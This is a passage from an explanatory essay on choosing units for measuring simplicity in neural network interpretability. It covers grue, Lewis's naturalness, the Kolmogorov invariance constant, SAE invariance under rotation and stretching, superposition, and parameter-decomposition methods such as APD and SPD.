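Scorzato instead requires each theory to include a set of directly measurable quantities before comparing the theories' lengths. A direct measurement gives a value and a margin of error, and Scorzato requires the margin to be a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If someone measures an emerald's colour at about time t, the result is a single region of possible colours and times. Translating this region into grue and bleen splits it into two separate pieces, so grue does not count as directly measurable.

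The convexity requirement excludes some strange units. A unit that equals the first neuron before a certain date and the second neuron afterwards would fail in the way grue does. But a linear change of coordinates always maps convex regions to convex regions, so the neurons and the diagonals both meet the requirement.

### Counting entities, and Lewis's reply

Counting things instead of hypotheses raises a similar difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns what the theory says exists. The two often conflict. For example, postulating Neptune added a planet but let astronomers explain irregularities in other planets' orbits without complicating the laws of motion.

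Parsimony can refer to the number of kinds of thing or to the number of individual things. In an SAE, the dictionary size is roughly the number of kinds, and L0 is the number of individuals present on one input. Feature splitting can lower L0 while enlarging the dictionary, so whether it makes an account more parsimonious depends on which count we use.

Philosophers usually read Occam's razor as a rule about kinds, but the result of applying it then depends on how one divides the world into kinds. The encyclopedia's example is a newly found particle made of familiar smaller particles in a new arrangement, which may or may not be a new kind. Some philosophers avoid this problem by applying the razor only to fundamental entities and not counting derivative ones. If neurons are fundamental, directions built from them don't count, so a dictionary of a million entries is as parsimonious as one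 of a hundred, whereas if the learned directions are fundamental, the larger dictionary is much less parsimonious. *Simplicity as a Guide to Scientific Metaphysics* adds that different ways of dividing a system into components are relevant to different classes of interactions, which suggests that the right count may depend on what a researcher wants to do with the parts.

The best-known reply is Lewis's (1983) argument in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language we use to describe them. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of negative charge, which Lewis would rank far above the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* explains that Lewis takes the laws of nature to be the generalisations that are strongest and simplest to state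 in a language whose predicates pick out natural properties. On this view, a language with "grue" as a basic word is the wrong one for judging simplicity, even if its sentences are short.

Lewis agrees that a vocabulary must be chosen before simplicity can be judged, but denies that the choice is arbitrary. He thinks physicists discover which properties are natural in the course of discovering laws. On his view, the best reason to believe in a previously unsuspected property, such as the "colours" of quarks, is that no satisfactory system of laws can do without it.

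In practice, then, scientists develop and judge the vocabulary and the laws together. Doing the same for networks would mean treating a proposed set of units as a hypothesis and asking how good an account of the network it permits. Advocates of description length already do something close to this. Naturalness gives little direct help, since activation along a neuron and activation along a diagonal are both far from anything in fundamental physics. The nearest thing a network has to a built-in vocabulary is its architecture, which at some sites singles out the neurons. Dorr and Hawthorne also report that philosophers disagree about whether naturalness is a legitimate notion.

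### The invariance theorem and its constant

Computer science seems to offer a way around the choice of vocabulary. Let $K_L(s)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, measured with programs in the language L. By the invariance theorem, any two universal languages (languages that can express every possible computation) have a constant C such that for every string s

$$|K_{L_1}(s) - K_{L_2}(s)| < C$$

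Chater and Vitányi, in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, use C++ and Java to explain why the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant. A C++ program that translates Java can be written, and it has a fixed length in bits. Putting the shortest Java program for a string s after this translator gives a C++ program for s, so the shortest C++ program for s is no longer than the shortest Java program plus the translator. The same holds in the other direction. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether one measures complexity in C++, Java or Prolog.

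The constant C depends on the two languages and not on s, so it becomes negligible as strings grow. But explanations have a finite length, so the constant can determine which one is shorter. Suppose the shortest statement of account A takes 200 bits on a machine U, and the shortest statement of account B takes 260. We can define another machine, V, that prints account B if the program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, V removes that bit and runs the rest as U would.

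| | Bits on U | Bits on V |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | 200 | 201 |
| Account B | 260 | 1 |

V can compute everything U can, and the theorem holds for the pair. A program that makes U imitate V has to contain account B, so it needs about 260 bits, and C is at least that large. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe this trick as burying the complexity inside the machine, and point out that a suitable machine can reverse the complexity order of any two strings.

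More data can undo the reversal. Suppose the accounts describe activation vectors, and that once Bob has the account, he needs another 9 bits for each vector under A and 10 under B. On U, A is always shorter. On V, B is shorter for the first 199 vectors, the two are equal at 200, and A is shorter from then on. This is why people call the constant harmless in the limit.

It matters when both accounts need the same number of bits per vector, because A then keeps its 60-bit lead on U and B keeps its 200-bit lead on V, however many vectors are described. Rival accounts of a network can easily be in this position. In the two-neuron layer, for example, a code that used the neurons and a rule about whether they were equal or opposite took 9 bits per vector, the same as the code that used the diagonals, so more activations would not separate those two accounts.

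The usual response is that nobody would choose V, and that the languages people would actually choose differ only by small constants. Delahaye and Zenil tried to test this. Simple strings should turn up more often than complicated ones among the outputs of many small programs, so if two kinds of computer are both "natural", they should produce the same strings most often. They ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 256 elementary cellular automata (rows of cells that update according to their neighbours), and counted the three-bit strings in the outputs. After they grouped strings that were mirror images or had 0 and 1 swapped, the groups had the same order of frequency for both kinds of computer.

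That is mildly encouraging, but with only three such groups, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. Explaining a network also involves far more than three bits.

### From the language to the encoding

Even if every sensible description language gave the same ranking, someone would still have to decide how to write the objects down. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) met this problem in *Cognitive Thermometers* while asking why human languages have words for some meanings and not others. One proposal is that languages have words for the simple meanings, and testing this requires a measure of simplicity.

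There are 65,536 ways to sort sixteen objects into members and non-members, and each defines a category. With nine logical operators available, every category has a formula of at most eight symbols. With NAND ("not both") as the only operator, some categories need sixteen symbols, and with only OR and NOT, some need thirty-five.

The choice of operators can also reverse a ranking. With OR and NOT, "A or B" takes one operator and "not both A and B" takes three. With only NAND, "A or B" takes three operators and "not both A and B" takes one.

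The invariance theorem covers only full programming languages, so it doesn't apply to these logical languages or to the codes that researchers use for activations. Even for Kolmogorov complexity, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik argue that the theorem only moves the arbitrary choice from the language to the encoding of the objects. In their example, quantifiers such as "most" and "at least four" must be turned into strings of bits before their complexity can be computed, and different ways of doing this can rank the quantifiers differently.

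Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report simulations in which researchers tried to infer a learner's primitives, in this case its logical operators, from the way it learned categories, and succeeded in well under one percent of the simulated experiments. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik prefer to measure how easily neural networks learn a meaning, because two quite different architectures learned meanings in largely the same order of difficulty. They accept that this agreement cannot extend to every imaginable set of meanings, since different learners are good at different things.

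### Rotating and stretching activations

Researchers record an activation vector as a list of coordinates, but at many sites in a transformer the coordinate axes have no special status. If description length depended on those axes, the features that minimized it would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of encoding.

For an SAE trained with squared error, that worry is largely mistaken. Let D be the dictionary, with its directions as columns, let z be the latents, and let $\hat{x} = Dz + b$ be the reconstruction of an activation vector x. A rotation is a matrix Q with $Q^\top Q = I$. Rotate the activations, the dictionary and the constant term together, so that x becomes Qx, D becomes QD and b becomes Qb, and leave z alone. The reconstruction becomes $Q\hat{x}$, and

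$$\|Qx - Q\hat{x}\|^2 = (x-\hat{x})^\top Q^\top Q\,(x-\hat{x}) = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

The error and L0 are the same because the latents have not changed. The encoder can still compute them if its weights change from $W_{\text{enc}}$ to $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$, because $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top Qx = W_{\text{enc}}x$. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a counterpart for the rotated ones with the same score. If $D$ was the best dictionary before the rotation, $QD$ is the best one after it, with the same directions written in the new coordinates.

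For instance, rotating the two-neuron layer clockwise by 45 degrees sends the activation (3, 3) to about (4.24, 0) and the dictionary entry (1, 1) to about (1.41, 0). The number of nonzero coordinates falls from two to one, but the latent is still 3. The count of active coordinates therefore depends on the axes, unlike the count of active latents.

Rotating the activations can still make a small difference. It can change the number of bits needed to send the dictionary, because rounding usually works along the axes, though this matters less as the amount of data grows. Some common training algorithms also adjust the step size separately for each parameter, so training on rotated activations might produce a different dictionary even though the best score is the same.

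Stretching is different. For a general invertible matrix A in place of Q, the latents and L0 again stay the same, but the error becomes

$$\|Ax - A\hat{x}\|^2 = (x-\hat{x})^\top A^\top A\,(x-\hat{x})$$

which usually differs from the old error. This can change which dictionary wins. Suppose that half of a layer's activations are (2, 0) and half are (0, 1), and that there is room for only one dictionary entry. Multiplying the second coordinate by 3 turns (0, 1) into (0, 3).

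| Activations | Mean error, first axis only | Mean error, second axis only | Better entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 | first axis |
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 4.5 | 2 | second axis |

Either entry is active on half the inputs, so L0 doesn't separate them. A larger dictionary would not remove the problem. Suppose the penalty is λ = 2 for each active latent. Using a latent for (0, 1) reduces the squared error by only 1, which is less than the penalty, but using one for (0, 3) reduces it by 9, which is more. Whether the second property appears as a feature therefore depends on the scale of its axis.

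Although a network has a definite scale, that scale may make no difference to what the network does, because the weights that follow can exactly cancel a stretch of the activations, as in Elhage and colleagues' argument about word embeddings. Two models could therefore behave identically on every input while the same SAE method found different features in them.

Measuring the error at the network's output removes this dependence. If the next layer multiplies its input by $W$, the stretched network multiplies by $WA^{-1}$ instead. The stretched reconstruction $A\hat{x}$ then produces $WA^{-1}A\hat{x} = W\hat{x}$, the same result as in the original network, so any error that depends only on the output is unchanged. Dividing each direction's error by how much the activations vary in that direction also cancels the stretch.

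But the two remedies can give different rankings. In the example, dividing each axis by its mean square makes the two entries exactly equal on either scale. If the next layer uses only the second coordinate, measuring error at the output ranks the second axis higher on either scale. A researcher has to decide which kind of error matters, because the activations don't determine which.

### What has to be settled in advance

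The derivations suggest that a description length for SAEs needs no prior list of features and doesn't depend on the orientation of the axes. It does require four other choices.

- The error measure, since stretching one axis was enough to change the winner.
- The class of codes. A code that may use a rule linking the two neurons does as well as the diagonals, and one that must send each neuron separately does worse.
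- The data. The four vectors in the two-neuron example lay on the diagonals, but inputs whose vectors lay along the neuron axes would favour the neurons. Inputs that occur naturally may also give a different answer from activations that a researcher has altered on purpose.
- The precision. If each number costs b bits, n vectors take 2bn bits with the neurons and 4b + (1 + b)n with the diagonals. At 8 bits the diagonals become shorter at the fifth vector, and at 2 bits only at the ninth.

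Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, come close to saying that nothing else is needed. They look for the shortest program that prints a whole table Z of activation vectors. The program describes each vector with a "sentence" of discrete symbols, uses a function f to turn sentences into vectors, and then corrects the remaining errors. Its length is

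$$K(p_w) + K(W \mid p_w) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)$$

where W is the list of sentences and $p_w$ says how probable each sentence is. The search chooses the symbols, the sentences and the function together so as to minimise the total. For this reason Elmoznino and colleagues say that the parts are not free parameters but intrinsic to the representation.

Within their framework that is right, and it fairly answers anyone who thinks the symbols must come from outside. But the framework already contains most of the choices in the list. The parts are discrete, the corrections are based on a Normal distribution of errors, and the activations must be rounded to finite precision. If the distribution has the same fixed spread in every direction, the corrections get longer in proportion to the squared error, and stretching an axis changes the result as before. The search is also intractable, so in general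 one can only estimate the answer, and they leave a precise method to future work.

The argument from grue therefore shows that any measure of simplicity requires some prior choice, but it does not show what its supporters need, which is that the choice must be a list of units. Someone who decides to use flat dictionaries of single directions, for example, has chosen what kind of thing a unit is but can still learn from the data which directions are the units. A narrower class of codes leaves less to discover from the data.

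### Compositional description length

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) tries to mark exactly where the interpreter's standpoint comes in. It treats a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, where each box is a function such as a matrix and the wires show what feeds into what. An interpretation assigns an explanation to each box. The compositional description length is the sum of two costs:

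$$L(M, I) = L^{\text{rep}}(M) + L^{\text{int}}(M, I)$$

The paper's measure adds two quantities. The first is the number of bits needed to represent the model, including both the diagram and the contents of each box. The paper calls this an objective structural cost. The second is the number of bits needed to explain what the boxes do to a particular interpreter, which rises with the distance between the boxes' behaviour and the concepts the interpreter already has. The paper proves that the sum is never smaller than the length of the shortest description of the explanation. By this measure, redrawing the model as simpler parts is worthwhile if it saves at least as many bits in the structure as it adds for the interpreter. Replacing linear parts with fewer nonlinear ones might fail that test.

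The paper's example is a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and scores two animals and two colours. It can be described as one large matrix, as a diagram in which the animal and colour outputs both depend on a shared layer, or as a diagram in which the colour output no longer depends on that layer. The paper counts 16 bits for each box or wire and 8 for each parameter. The last column shows the result of counting 100 bits for each box or wire instead.

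| Version | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits at 16 each | Bits at 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,348 |
| Shared layer | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,664 |
| Separate colour output | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,500 |

The version with a separate colour output has fewer parts and fewer parameters than the one with a shared layer, so it is simpler however much each part or parameter counts. That comparison is independent of the interpreter and almost independent of the code. The separate-output version's advantage over the single matrix, however, depends on the interpreter's choice, because it disappears once a box or wire counts for more than about nine parameters. So the structural measure is objective only after someone has decided how much boxes, wires and parameters count.

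The paper accepts that one must choose a coding distribution, which fixes how many bits each structure takes. It recommends one that gives short codes to the structures we expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks structures in the same order as the interpreter would, compressing the model is guaranteed to lower the total. But whoever writes that code must already know which structures the interpreter finds easier, and this is much of what the units-first side wanted to settle first.

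Inferring what people want from what they do is a formally parallel problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour perfectly still has to divide it into R and p, and any R fits if p is chosen to match. Preferring simple pairs doesn't solve this. One pair has a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed behaviour. Another has a perfectly greedy planner and a reward for doing whatever the person does. Short programs can build both from any pair that fits, so the complexity of each is within a small constant of the minimum. Reversing the sign of both R and p also changes the complexity very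 little, so an observer can't determine whether the person wants something or wants to avoid it by preferring the simpler pair. These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a tailor-made one could encode the favoured pair as a single 0, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. Interpretability researchers have one advantage over this observer, who sees only behaviour, because they can look inside the system and change its parts.

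## The case for neurons and the case for learned features

Researchers who can look inside a network still have to decide which of its parts an account should mention. Some choose the neurons, because the network's arithmetic handles each one separately. Others choose learned directions, because a network may need to represent more properties than it has neurons.

### The argument from the nonlinear function

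ReLU gives different results in neuron coordinates and in diagonal ones, which is why the neuron axes are a privileged basis. Even a quarter turn, which puts the two axes back on top of each other, changes the result. Take the vector v = (3, −1) and the quarter turn Q, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). Turning first gives (1, 3), and ReLU leaves that unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), and turning that gives (0, 3). So

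$$\text{ReLU}(Qv) = (1, 3) \quad\text{but}\quad Q\,\text{ReLU}(v) = (0, 3)$$

ReLU does not commute with the quarter turn, because the turn changes the sign of one coordinate and ReLU treats positive and negative values differently.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) identifies which changes of coordinates can pass through ReLU. These are the invertible matrices A that have a partner B with ReLU(Av) = B ReLU(v) for every v. The only such matrices are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. The paper also proves that the neurons' directions can be recovered from this set of matrices alone. ReLU therefore fixes the directions of the units but not their scale. For example, doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights at the same time leaves the network's output unchanged.

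This argument for a choice of units doesn't rely on simplicity. It also supports the assumption in the two-neuron example that Bob knew the neuron axes in advance, because anyone who has the network has those axes.

Neurons also divide up the work of an MLP exactly. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $d_i$ is its column of the down-projection matrix, the MLP's output, apart from any constant term, is

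$$m = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

Each neuron calculates $h_i$ from its own incoming weights, without using any other neuron's result, and then adds a multiple of one fixed vector. Calculating the amount of a diagonal requires two neurons. For example, the amount of (1, 1) is half the sum of their activations. A set of directions can therefore give a shorter description of the activations but a longer description of the computation that produced them.

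Neurons also have practical advantages. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE usually leaves part of each activation unexplained. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits through SAE latents, they had to include this error in the circuit. They also note that keeping a learned dictionary up to date while a model is still training takes a lot of compute. They think newer architectures may be making neurons sparser, since mixture-of-experts models send each input through only a few of their MLPs. Until researchers know more about what the true features are like, Arora and colleagues consider it prudent to learn as much as possible from neurons first.

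The argument applies to the MLP activations, where the nonlinear function acts. In gated layers, the coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication also singles out the neurons. The argument fails for the MLP outputs and the residual stream because, as with word embeddings, the weights that follow can undo a rotation. Normalisation steps complicate this slightly, but Barez and colleagues note that neighbouring weights can absorb most of their effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes those axes special anyway.

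Even at the MLP activations, a privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) suggests when they might line up. With two neurons, ReLU sends every vector with a positive first coordinate and a negative second one to the first neuron's axis. If many inputs fall in that quadrant, the first neuron has to represent them alone. As expected, neurons in an image network that tended to be active together with others scored lower on an automated measure of interpretability.

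### Single neurons in brains

Neuroscience had the same dispute earlier. In the 1950s, as Klindt and colleagues recount, researchers found cells that responded selectively to dots against a contrasting background or to lines at a particular angle. Horace Barlow generalised this in 1972 with his single-neuron doctrine, which holds that individual sensory neurons represent individually meaningful features. On this view of vision, early cells detect lines, later ones combine them into shapes, and cells at the top respond to a hand or a friend's face. This view inspired convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition before transformers.

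Many cells show mixed selectivity, which means that they respond to combinations of things rather than to one thing. This can be useful. Suppose the activity of one cell is 1 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and a second cell does the same for B. No threshold on a weighted sum of the two can detect when exactly one of A and B is present. Adding a third cell that is active only when both are present makes this easy, because A + B − 2(A and B) is 1 when exactly one is present and 0 otherwise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex by Rigotti and colleagues that fit this account. The recorded activity varied in more independent ways than the activity of a simulated population of unmixed cells with the same noise. Other work in the survey found that mixing can make A and B harder to recover individually,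 so whether it helps depends on what information the rest of the brain needs.

Evidence from brains gives only limited support to either side. Real neurons have thresholds, as artificial ones do, yet many respond to a mix of features. But a mixed cell may represent a useful combination of features rather than two that happen to share a cell. Klindt and colleagues found directions across neurons that looked more coherent than single neurons, both in an image network and in recordings from visual cortex. In the image network, however, this gap existed before training, so learning can't explain all of it.

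### Why a network might store more features than dimensions

Some neurons in language models have a clear meaning. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Disabling one such neuron raised the prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. Many other neurons each respond to several unrelated things. Advocates of learned features usually attribute this to superposition, and their main argument comes from a small model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022.

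The input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze them into a vector h with fewer dimensions and then recover them:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

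The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

$$\sum_i (1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} (W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum penalizes failing to represent features, and the second penalizes interference between them. Storing only the first feature, W = [1, 0], gives a total penalty of 1 + 0. Storing both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], gives 0 + 2, which is worse. A linear model therefore gains nothing from sharing the dimension.

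With the ReLU, the code reads both features correctly when only one is active. If only the first is present at strength 1, then h = 1, the second feature's readout is −1, and ReLU turns that into 0. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected error for features that are independently either 1, with probability p, or 0. It is 2p² if the features share h, since both outputs are wrong when both features are present, and p if the code stores one feature and always answers 0 for the other.

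| Each feature present on | Error, one feature stored | Error, both stored | Variance of each feature recovered when both are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 10% of inputs | 0.1 | 0.02 | 89% |
| 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 99% |

Sharing therefore gives a lower error than storing one feature whenever p is below one half. (Guessing the missing feature's average instead of 0 would lower the error of storing one feature from p to p(1 − p), and sharing would then give the lower error only when p is below one third.) The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, so a researcher using a linear probe could miss a feature that the next ReLU layer can read quite well.

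Three features can be represented in a plane as directions 120 degrees apart. If one is active at strength 1, the readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If two are active at strength 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature appears half as strong as it is. If all three are active at strength 1, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish them from an input with no active features. Rare features seldom coincide, so this interference causes little error on average.

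Training produces these arrangements on its own. With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important when features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap positively, by about 0.31 at unit length, so ReLU alone can't remove the interference. A negative constant b can remove it, but it also reduces the readings of features that are present.

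The same conditions seem to hold for a language model, since a text might mention a great many things and almost none of them come up at any given token. High-dimensional spaces also have much more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are noisily simulating larger, sparser ones. On this view, the learned features are also neurons, but of a larger network that nobody has trained.

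However, no nonlinear function acts on h in this model, so h resembles the residual stream more than the MLP activations. The argument for superposition is therefore most direct where the argument for neurons fails. In other small models, though, Elhage and colleagues found that both clean and polysemantic neurons can form, and that networks can compute absolute values in superposition, but they say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

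Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because training can produce them even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The apparent meaning of a neuron also needs to be compared with a control. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activated trained neurons.

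### From superposition to dictionaries

Standard methods such as principal component analysis cannot find every feature in superposition, because they return at most one direction per dimension. A larger dictionary at least has enough entries for all the features. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, also give reason to hope that the features are recoverable. They show that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if most of the numbers in the long list are zero.

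Shi and colleagues examine several assumptions behind this inference. Each feature must be a single direction that can be present in different amounts. Few enough features must be active at once, and how few depends on the method used to recover them. If k are active, methods that search for the sparsest explanation need a layer width roughly proportional to k, while a single linear readout that works for every combination needs a width closer to k². An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear step, so the guarantees for a full search don't automatically apply to it. Using a separate SAE for each layer also relies on the feature being present at that layer, although the network might build it up over several.

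The hardest assumption to justify is that the learned directions are the ones the network uses. Compressed sensing usually starts with known directions and recovers the amounts, whereas interpretability researchers know neither. Getting the amounts right doesn't prove that assumption. An SAE produces a dictionary whether or not any of these assumptions hold, so producing one is no evidence for them.

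### The strong feature hypothesis

Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak linear hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong one, that all concepts are best represented as directions. Many successful experiments with probes, steering and SAEs support the weak version. The strong feature hypothesis adds that every part of the computation consists of such directions, and that each has one meaning a person could understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network.

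It is hard to say what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" might be one feature or a combination of features for breeds, or both might exist. Some quantities may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could discover the counter's purpose by looking at the program's inputs. A network could contain directions like this, and a list of the texts that activate them would look random.

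A deeper objection is that a network may contain knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit. A chess program can move knights correctly because of how its parts work together, with no component that represents the rule. Some knowledge must be tacit, because a stored rule needs machinery to apply it, and that machinery can't itself consist entirely of stored rules. If so, circuits may be more fundamental than features, and features may be by-products of some circuits.

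Dictionaries can still be useful, but this undermines the hope that a larger one will always be a better explanation. Suppose a model represents shapes in three colours and three forms, with all nine combinations equally common. A dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and form, or nine, one for each combination. It could also have just two units, "colour" and "form", if units can have more than two states. Coding each unit separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues require, gives the following results.

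| Units | Number of directions | Active directions per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate properties | 6 | 2 | 5.51 |
| Nine combinations | 9 | 1 | 4.53 |
| Two units with three values each | 6 | 2 | 3.17 |

Among ordinary latents, the nine combinations score best on both L0 and description length, but they don't capture what red squares and red circles have in common. The two natural variables, colour and shape, score best on description length only if the code allows units with several values. A single unit with nine values would also take 3.17 bits, but it would need three more directions. Assuming that every feature is a single on-or-off direction can therefore make a simplicity criterion select the wrong units.

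### Subspaces, curves and bound pairs

Several recent proposals drop that assumption. The usual example is the days of the week, which form a cycle. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found days, months and years arranged in circles, each within a two-dimensional subspace, and that replacing the activity in such a subspace changed a model's answers. The interpretation is disputed, since correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer can also produce a circle.

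If a circle is one feature, an ordinary SAE can keep splitting it into more directions with no natural stopping point. With n evenly spaced directions, reconstructing a point on the unit circle halfway between two neighbours takes a total activation of 1/cos(π/n), which is 1.41 for four directions, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen. Adding directions lowers the L1 penalty without revealing anything new about the feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a more general result for features that can't be reduced to one dimension, and argues for learning subspaces instead.

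Curved features raise a further problem, because a flat subspace may contain the curve without showing its shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds many curved structures in a language model that affect its behaviour. An SAE can reconstruct them by "tiling", with each latent covering a short stretch of the curve. In practice the tiles are often fragmented, and comparing the latents' directions for similarity isn't always enough to reassemble them. A researcher who reads the latents one at a time would see a set of narrow detectors and could easily miss the variable they jointly represent.

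In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), the unit is a region of activation space together with a small subspace for variation inside it. The paper describes an activation by the region it belongs to and how it differs from that region's centre. The same direction can therefore mean different things in different regions, which a single global dictionary doesn't allow.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) start from a different problem in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because addition ignores order. They propose that networks bind each word (a filler) to its position (a role). Each pair is represented by the matrix $f r^\top$, where $f$ is the filler's vector and $r$ is the role's. Summing these matrices and applying a linear map gives the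 sentence's vector.

For instance, let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let subject be (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either matrix by the subject's vector gives its first column, which is the word in subject position.

An ordinary dictionary could also distinguish the sentences by having separate entries for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But a thousand words in ten roles would need 10,000 entries, rather than 1,010 vectors (one for each word and each role) and the linear map. McCoy and colleagues doubt that networks learn so many separate entries, and their tests support that doubt. After fitting their equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, they could still predict the representations of sentences in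 which it was.

They found this kind of structure in seven language models. Replacing a model's own representations with those from the equation changed its behaviour little. They could also move "clever" from the subject to the object in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. This is good evidence that the models use something close to bound pairs on these tasks. But the fitting procedure learns only the vectors and the linear map, so the researchers have to specify beforehand which fillers and roles each input contains.

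## The case for describing parameters instead of activations

Neurons and learned features are both ways of describing activations. Some researchers think activations are the wrong thing to describe, because they are the results of a computation that the weights and nonlinear functions carry out. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) warn in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that decomposing each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features that explain the statistical structure of the activations instead of the features that the model uses in its computations.

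In the two-neuron layer, for example, an SAE would learn both diagonals. But if the next layer is a single unit that adds the two neurons, a description of its weights, (1, 1), would include only the first diagonal. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the related point that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. Here the next unit uses only the sum, which isn't enough to reconstruct an activation such as (2, −2).

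This argument doesn't prove that studying activations must fail, since the directions that explain the activations may often be the ones the model uses. One of the post's authors agreed in the comments that the argument was not decisive.

A second objection concerns transcoders, relatives of the SAE that take an MLP's input and predict its output through a sparse set of latents. A transcoder is usually much wider than the MLP it replaces, so it can perform computations that the MLP could not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) argues that a transcoder may therefore predict the right outputs through a different computation. If researchers divide up the weights instead, any combination of the parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

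### From APD to SPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD is intended to minimise "mechanistic description length", the length of a description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. According to the paper, a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long, and its parts are polysemantic.

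APD treats all the network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of parameter components, which are vectors of the same length. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in several neurons across several layers, a single component can contain all the weights involved. Setting that component to zero should not change the network's output on inputs that don't require the fact.

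Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into components that must sum to the original weights. As few components as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be simple. APD measures simplicity by rank, the number of independent directions a matrix can produce as output. On three toy networks with known mechanisms, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons, APD recovered those mechanisms with a small error.

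*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why APD was hard to extend. Each component needs as much memory as the whole network, the researcher must guess how many components an input requires, and the gradients that APD uses to estimate a component's importance are often misleading. The paper's method, SPD, instead uses rank-one parts, each confined to one of the network's weight matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, this reduces the size of a part from about 2.4 million numbers to 3,840. SPD also learns to estimate which parts the network can do without, and tests the estimate by removing random amounts of those parts. It worked on toy networks that were too hard for APD, but it didn't group the rank-one parts into full components, and the right groups were already known for those networks.

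### How VPD works

The third method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), dates from April 2026 and is the first in this line to decompose a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

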